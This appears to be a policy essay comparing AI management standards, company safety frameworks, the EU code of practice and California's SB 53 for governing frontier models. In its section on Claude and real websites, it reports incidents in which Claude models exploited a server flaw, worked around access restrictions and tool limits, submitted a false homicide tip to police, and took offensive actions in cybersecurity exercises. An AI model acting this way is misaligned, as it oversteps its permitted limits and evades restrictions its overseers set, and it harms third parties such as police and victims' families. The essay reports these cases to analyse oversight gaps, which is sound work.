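| Loss of human control | Consider possible consequences for individuals and society | Whether to test if a model evades monitoring or resists being shut down |
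| Incident reporting | Correct nonconformities; plan how to tell users about incidents, if the developer adopts that control | Deadlines, public reports, and whether to tell people who are not users |

The gaps exist because the standard, as Google Cloud notes, "does not mandate specific AI controls". Discrimination law limits how loose a recruitment agency can make its own criteria, but frontier developers have been subject to much less law of this kind.

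A developer can fill the gaps itself. If its AI policy promises that outside experts will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before release, an auditor can record a nonconformity when the developer releases a model without these tests. But a competitor that made no such promise could release a similar model untested and receive no nonconformity, as with the two agencies that set different limits on bias.

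For the third row, a developer could also seek certification to ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security in much more detail, and include the servers that hold its model weights in the certificate's scope. An auditor would still judge the protection against the developer's own risk assessment. If the developer planned only for ordinary criminals, the auditor could accept controls that would not stop a foreign intelligence service.

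### What the companies' own frameworks add

Frontier developers mostly deal with these concerns in frontier safety frameworks. In such a document, a company names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and commits to precautions if a model reaches them. For example, it might promise to strengthen its security before training the model further.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with general risk management standards such as ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894. It largely leaves out ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard covers a whole management system, of which risk management is only one part.

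The frameworks cover some subjects that the standards miss. Some set up channels for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not explicitly address. The frameworks also often provide for outside experts, and OpenAI's mentions third-party tests. Ziosi and colleagues consider outside testing crucial for frontier AI but find that risk management standards rarely include it.

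The standards are better than the frameworks at explaining what a result means. A framework may set a threshold without giving a reason for it or estimating how likely and how serious the harm would be if a model crossed it. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 also make top management accountable for risk and treat oversight as a separate function. Most frameworks are vague about whether the people in charge get enough staff and money.

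An invented example shows why the link between a threshold and a risk matters. Suppose 100 groups a year try to break into power grids and 1% succeed, which makes one successful attack a year. A new model passes a test of hacking skill, and experts estimate that 3% would succeed with its help. Releasing the model would then add two successful attacks a year. If only five groups a year were trying, releasing the same model would add one successful attack every ten years. Managers therefore cannot judge the risk from the test score alone. They also need estimates of the number of attackers and the damage from each attack.

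These estimates would be very rough. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that developers state how they handle uncertainty and why they chose a qualitative or quantitative approach. They also want companies to decide in advance what actions an evaluation can trigger, such as adding safeguards, stopping development or withholding release. That would make it harder for a developer to justify releasing a model after a bad result, particularly if it had published the options beforehand.

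### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described four kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude. The model had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

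According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July, it wrote in a form for tips about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia that it might have seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description of the perpetrator.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Claude's instructions, which barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The police treated the tip as spam and did not investigate it, but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

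Anthropic describes the impact of the cases it found as minimal. That is fair if it means nobody lost money or went to prison. But the police pointed out that such cases involve grieving families, and a false tip could have raised a family's hopes or wasted detectives' time.

Anthropic had held its certificate for 18 months when Claude sent the tip. Several of the standard's provisions bear on the case:

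- **Scope (Clause 4).** If the management system covers just the commercial products and not internal evaluations, an auditor may never look at this experiment.
- **Impact assessment (Clauses 6 and 8).** An assessment should consider what happens when a model acts on live websites whose owners have not agreed to take part. Someone who went through a list of common web forms might have thought of emergency services, complaints and crime tips.
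- **Monitoring and event logs (Annex A).** Logs let staff reconstruct what a model did, but only if somebody or something checks them. The standard sets no deadline for noticing a problem.
- **Incident communication (Annex A).** The control concerns users of the system, and the Philadelphia police were not users. Another control asks the organisation to work out what it has to report to interested parties, which could include them.

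Anthropic's response resembles the corrective action that Clause 10 requires. The company looked for related behaviour, notified each agency and turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such actions. At the next surveillance audit, an auditor whose scope included this work could check whether access had stayed off and whether staff now review instructions for gaps like the missing ban on forms.

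Neither the police nor anyone else could have relied on the certificate as assurance that Claude would leave their forms alone. The weakness was one missing line in a set of instructions. An auditor with a few days to review the whole company would probably have seen a procedure for approving experiments and perhaps two or three examples. If an audit did find fault with Anthropic's monitoring, normally only the company and Schellman would know.

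Anthropic's investigation of some earlier, more serious incidents, in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises, shows what examining a model directly adds. In its assessment, the company describes editing the record of one exercise to make it clearer to the model that it was not in a simulation, then running it again. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic published the record so that others could repeat the analysis, and gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wide access to investigate. An auditor of a management system would check that the company had a process for such investigations, but would not normally run the model.

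### How fast the models change

The most capable AI models change much faster than these standards do. IEEE 7000 took five years to write, and seven years passed between the two editions of BS 8611.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate for METR how quickly AI is improving on a set of mostly software tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They measure a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. They estimate that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

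At that rate, horizons would double ten times in three years, a 1,024-fold increase. In five years, the time IEEE 7000 took, they would double almost 17 times. Even during the comment and voting periods for an ISO/IEC draft, which can add up to half a year, horizons would more than triple.

The three-year figure should not be treated as a forecast. Ten doublings from 27 hours would give tasks that take a person about 14 years of full-time work, and METR could hardly pay people to attempt them for comparison. The measure would stop working long before then, and a standard that relied on it would need another measure.

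*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions. That would still mean between nine and eleven doublings in three years. The horizons were less certain, and one plausible error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a measured horizon of 27 hours, this gives a range of about 12 to 62 hours. If a standard required extra safeguards above 40 hours, a developer and an auditor could reasonably disagree about whether a model exceeded the threshold.

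Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such trends exaggerate what AI can do in real work. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, he calculates that horizons estimated on METR's scale are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown much more slowly than the trend predicts.

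Naam's figures are a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can replace an employee for three days. They are a weaker defence of slow standards, because even if horizons doubled only once a year, they would grow 32-fold between a standard's publication and its five-year review.

Some parts of a standard age more slowly. A rule that a named executive must approve each release could last for decades, while a list of hacking tests could be out of date before the final vote. ISO/IEC could keep the longer-lasting rules in a standard and put the tests in a Technical Specification. This would shorten the delay, though not remove it, because a Technical Specification needs a vote in the committee but not among all national bodies.

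### The routes on offer

Governments, standards bodies and companies are all working on rules for frontier AI. The table shows where this work stood in early December 2026.

| Route | Status | Legal force | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ISO/IEC or CEN-CENELEC standards for general-purpose models | None known to be published | Voluntary, unless the EU cites one as a harmonised standard or another law refers to it | The developer itself or a certifier; the European Commission for the legal duties |
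| EU code of practice | Published in July 2025 | Voluntary, but a recognised way to show compliance with binding duties | The European Commission's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Binding | The state's attorney general |
| Government measurement work | Continuing | None by itself | Government institutes, mostly with developers' consent |
| Industry drafts passed to formal bodies | No frontier safety standard known to have come from this route | None, until a law or contract refers to the result | Depends on the final document |

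The European Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC concerns high-risk systems, so the standards now in preparation will not specify how frontier developers should test general-purpose models. ISO/IEC's AI committee has a project on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The project could give developers and auditors common terms for such tests, but it would not by itself establish what a developer must do when a model does badly in one.

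**The EU code of practice.** The AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, and stricter ones for those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when a developer uses more than 10^25 calculations to train a model. Independent experts wrote a code that explains how to meet the duties. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

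Under that chapter, a developer has to write a framework for assessing and reducing systemic risks. METR (2025), which compared the code's measures with the duties in SB 53, reads this as including describing how the developer will identify and analyse risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and protect the model. Signatories also commit to making the framework "state-of-the-art". This partly solves the problem of speed, because a developer cannot stop at the best practice of 2025. It also makes the duty less precise, since the company and the AI Office may disagree about what counts as state of the art.

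The code gives less legal certainty than a harmonised standard, because signing it creates no presumption of conformity. A company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other adequate way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which gives them a much stronger reason to follow the code than ISO/IEC 42001.

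California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how they take account of national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally, two of the gaps in the earlier table.

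SB 53 does not require developers to follow a particular standard. A developer could write that it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and uses the standard for its general procedures, then set its own limits for dangerous capabilities. But the developer must publish its approach and follow it, and can face penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. Two developers can still choose different thresholds, as the two recruitment agencies did, but the public can compare them, which the agencies' clients could not do.

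Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The false tip in Philadelphia would probably not have counted, since the definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. The EU code also requires reports only of serious incidents. Anthropic's report therefore disclosed information that probably neither set of rules would have made public.

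Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 before it passed, but said it would prefer federal rules. In a later post on its SB 53 framework, it argued that the law should forbid laboratories from lying about following their own frameworks, and that transparency standards should be "flexible, lightweight requirements". Forbidding such lies would make published promises more reliable. Flexible standards are sensible while the science changes quickly, but they also suit the companies that have to follow them.

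Other states have passed or considered similar laws. A METR reference guide for AI lab staff covers New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as well as SB 53 and the EU code. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that match existing industry practice became law. It also describes the US government's stated goal of a federal framework that would override differing state laws, so developers cannot assume that SB 53 will keep its present form.

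NIST runs a project that writes early "zero drafts" of AI standards and passes them to formal standards bodies, so their committees have a text to discuss from the first meeting. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute also test frontier models. Committees can learn from these methods what a workable test looks like before trying to standardise it. Neither institute can stop a release, and a developer that gives access voluntarily can withdraw it.

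ISO and IEC let approved organisations submit a finished specification for national bodies to vote on. SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software, became ISO/IEC 5962 this way in 2021. Frontier developers could also submit a specification through an approved organisation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of several large developers, already publishes reports on safety frameworks that they could draw on.

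This would probably be the fastest way to an international standard. It would also give outsiders the least influence, because the companies would have made most of the choices before the first vote. Unlike a file format, which mainly affects the people who use it, a threshold for releasing a dangerous model affects many people who will never see the draft.

### The case for standards

Peter Cihon made an early and influential case for this route in *Standards for AI Governance*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He argued that international standards bodies already know how to get experts to agree and spread the resulting standards across borders. Companies adopt standards because customers ask for them, and multinationals often apply one set of procedures everywhere. Shared standards could also help rival laboratories and governments trust each other, because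 each could see that the others followed the same practices.

Trade law extends this reach. Members of the World Trade Organization should base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulations' aims. Countries without the experts to write a standard on dangerous-capability tests could therefore adopt a good ISO/IEC one into law.

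Wide adoption of a standard is valuable only if its requirements are good. Cihon himself warned that the standards then in preparation might improve markets and address ethical concerns without creating a culture of responsible deployment. His warning has proved partly right. ISO/IEC 42001 has spread to many countries, but it leaves the decision whether to release a dangerous model almost entirely to the company.

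The expertise of standards bodies is a better argument than that example may suggest. Ziosi and colleagues point out that engineers have refined risk management standards over decades in fields such as aviation and medical devices. Frontier developers write new frameworks with their own terms, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether one company's "high" risk matches another's "critical" risk. A standard could settle the vocabulary fairly soon, which would make the frameworks much easier for regulators to compare.

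The third argument is that lawmakers can build on standards. A parliament can require developers to measure a danger and leave the details to a standard, which experts can update without a new law. SB 53 and the AI Act both do this to some extent. But late standards can delay the legal duties too, as they did in the EU. California avoided that problem by requiring developers to publish something at once, using whatever standards exist.

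### The case against

Critics can object that the science is not ready. Engineers standardised the strength of machine guards after they knew how to measure force, but nobody has a comparable way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Anthropic had to rewrite the record of one exercise to find out whether Claude would behave differently if the exercise seemed more real. Another laboratory might have changed different details and seen a different result. Even METR, which specialises in such measurements, describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

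A bad standard could then be worse than none. If a committee adopted a weak test of whether a model would help with biological weapons, developers could pass it, advertise the result and cite it in court after an accident. They would also have less reason to pay for a better test.

Supporters can reply that a standard could require every developer to report how it tested a model, without prescribing the test. The report would state which version was tested, whether the safeguards were on, how long the testers spent, what tools they had, and what they failed to check. This would expose weak tests, since a reader who learned that two people had spent one afternoon looking for dangerous behaviour would know that a good result meant little. Such a standard would improve reporting, but it would not help a regulator who has to decide this month whether a model is safe enough to release.

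The second problem is that consensus is slow. The usual answer is to separate stable duties from tests that experts can replace quickly. That would help, but the experts would need the power to replace tests without a vote of several dozen countries. The more power the committee delegates, the less the result reflects the international agreement that made the standard attractive. An expert group with authority to update tests every few months would look more like a regulator than a standards committee.

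Dependence on developers is harder to answer, because they have the models, the logs and many of the people who know how to run the tests. They can also afford to send staff to meetings for years. The dispute over who sits on the EU's AI committee would be sharper for frontier models, because only a handful of companies train them, while thousands make CV-screening software. CSIS's finding about state laws suggests a circle in which companies develop a practice, lawmakers adopt it, and a later standard records it as the agreed best practice.

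Basing standards on companies' own practice is not always harmful. Frontier safety frameworks began as companies' own ideas, and some of them go further than the general risk standards on incidents and outside tests. A standard based on the best current practice would improve practice at the weakest developers. But it would do little to address a risk that all the leading developers preferred to ignore, or to introduce a precaution that all of them found too expensive.

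Outsiders need their own access to the models to break this dependence. A government could require developers to let independent evaluators test their models, choose the evaluators itself and pay them from a common fund, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat. It could also set the threshold for acceptable results and use a standard only for the method of measurement, as a hospital can require a particular transparency level from a robot maker. Developers would still know more about their models than anyone else, but they would no longer decide alone which results were good enough.
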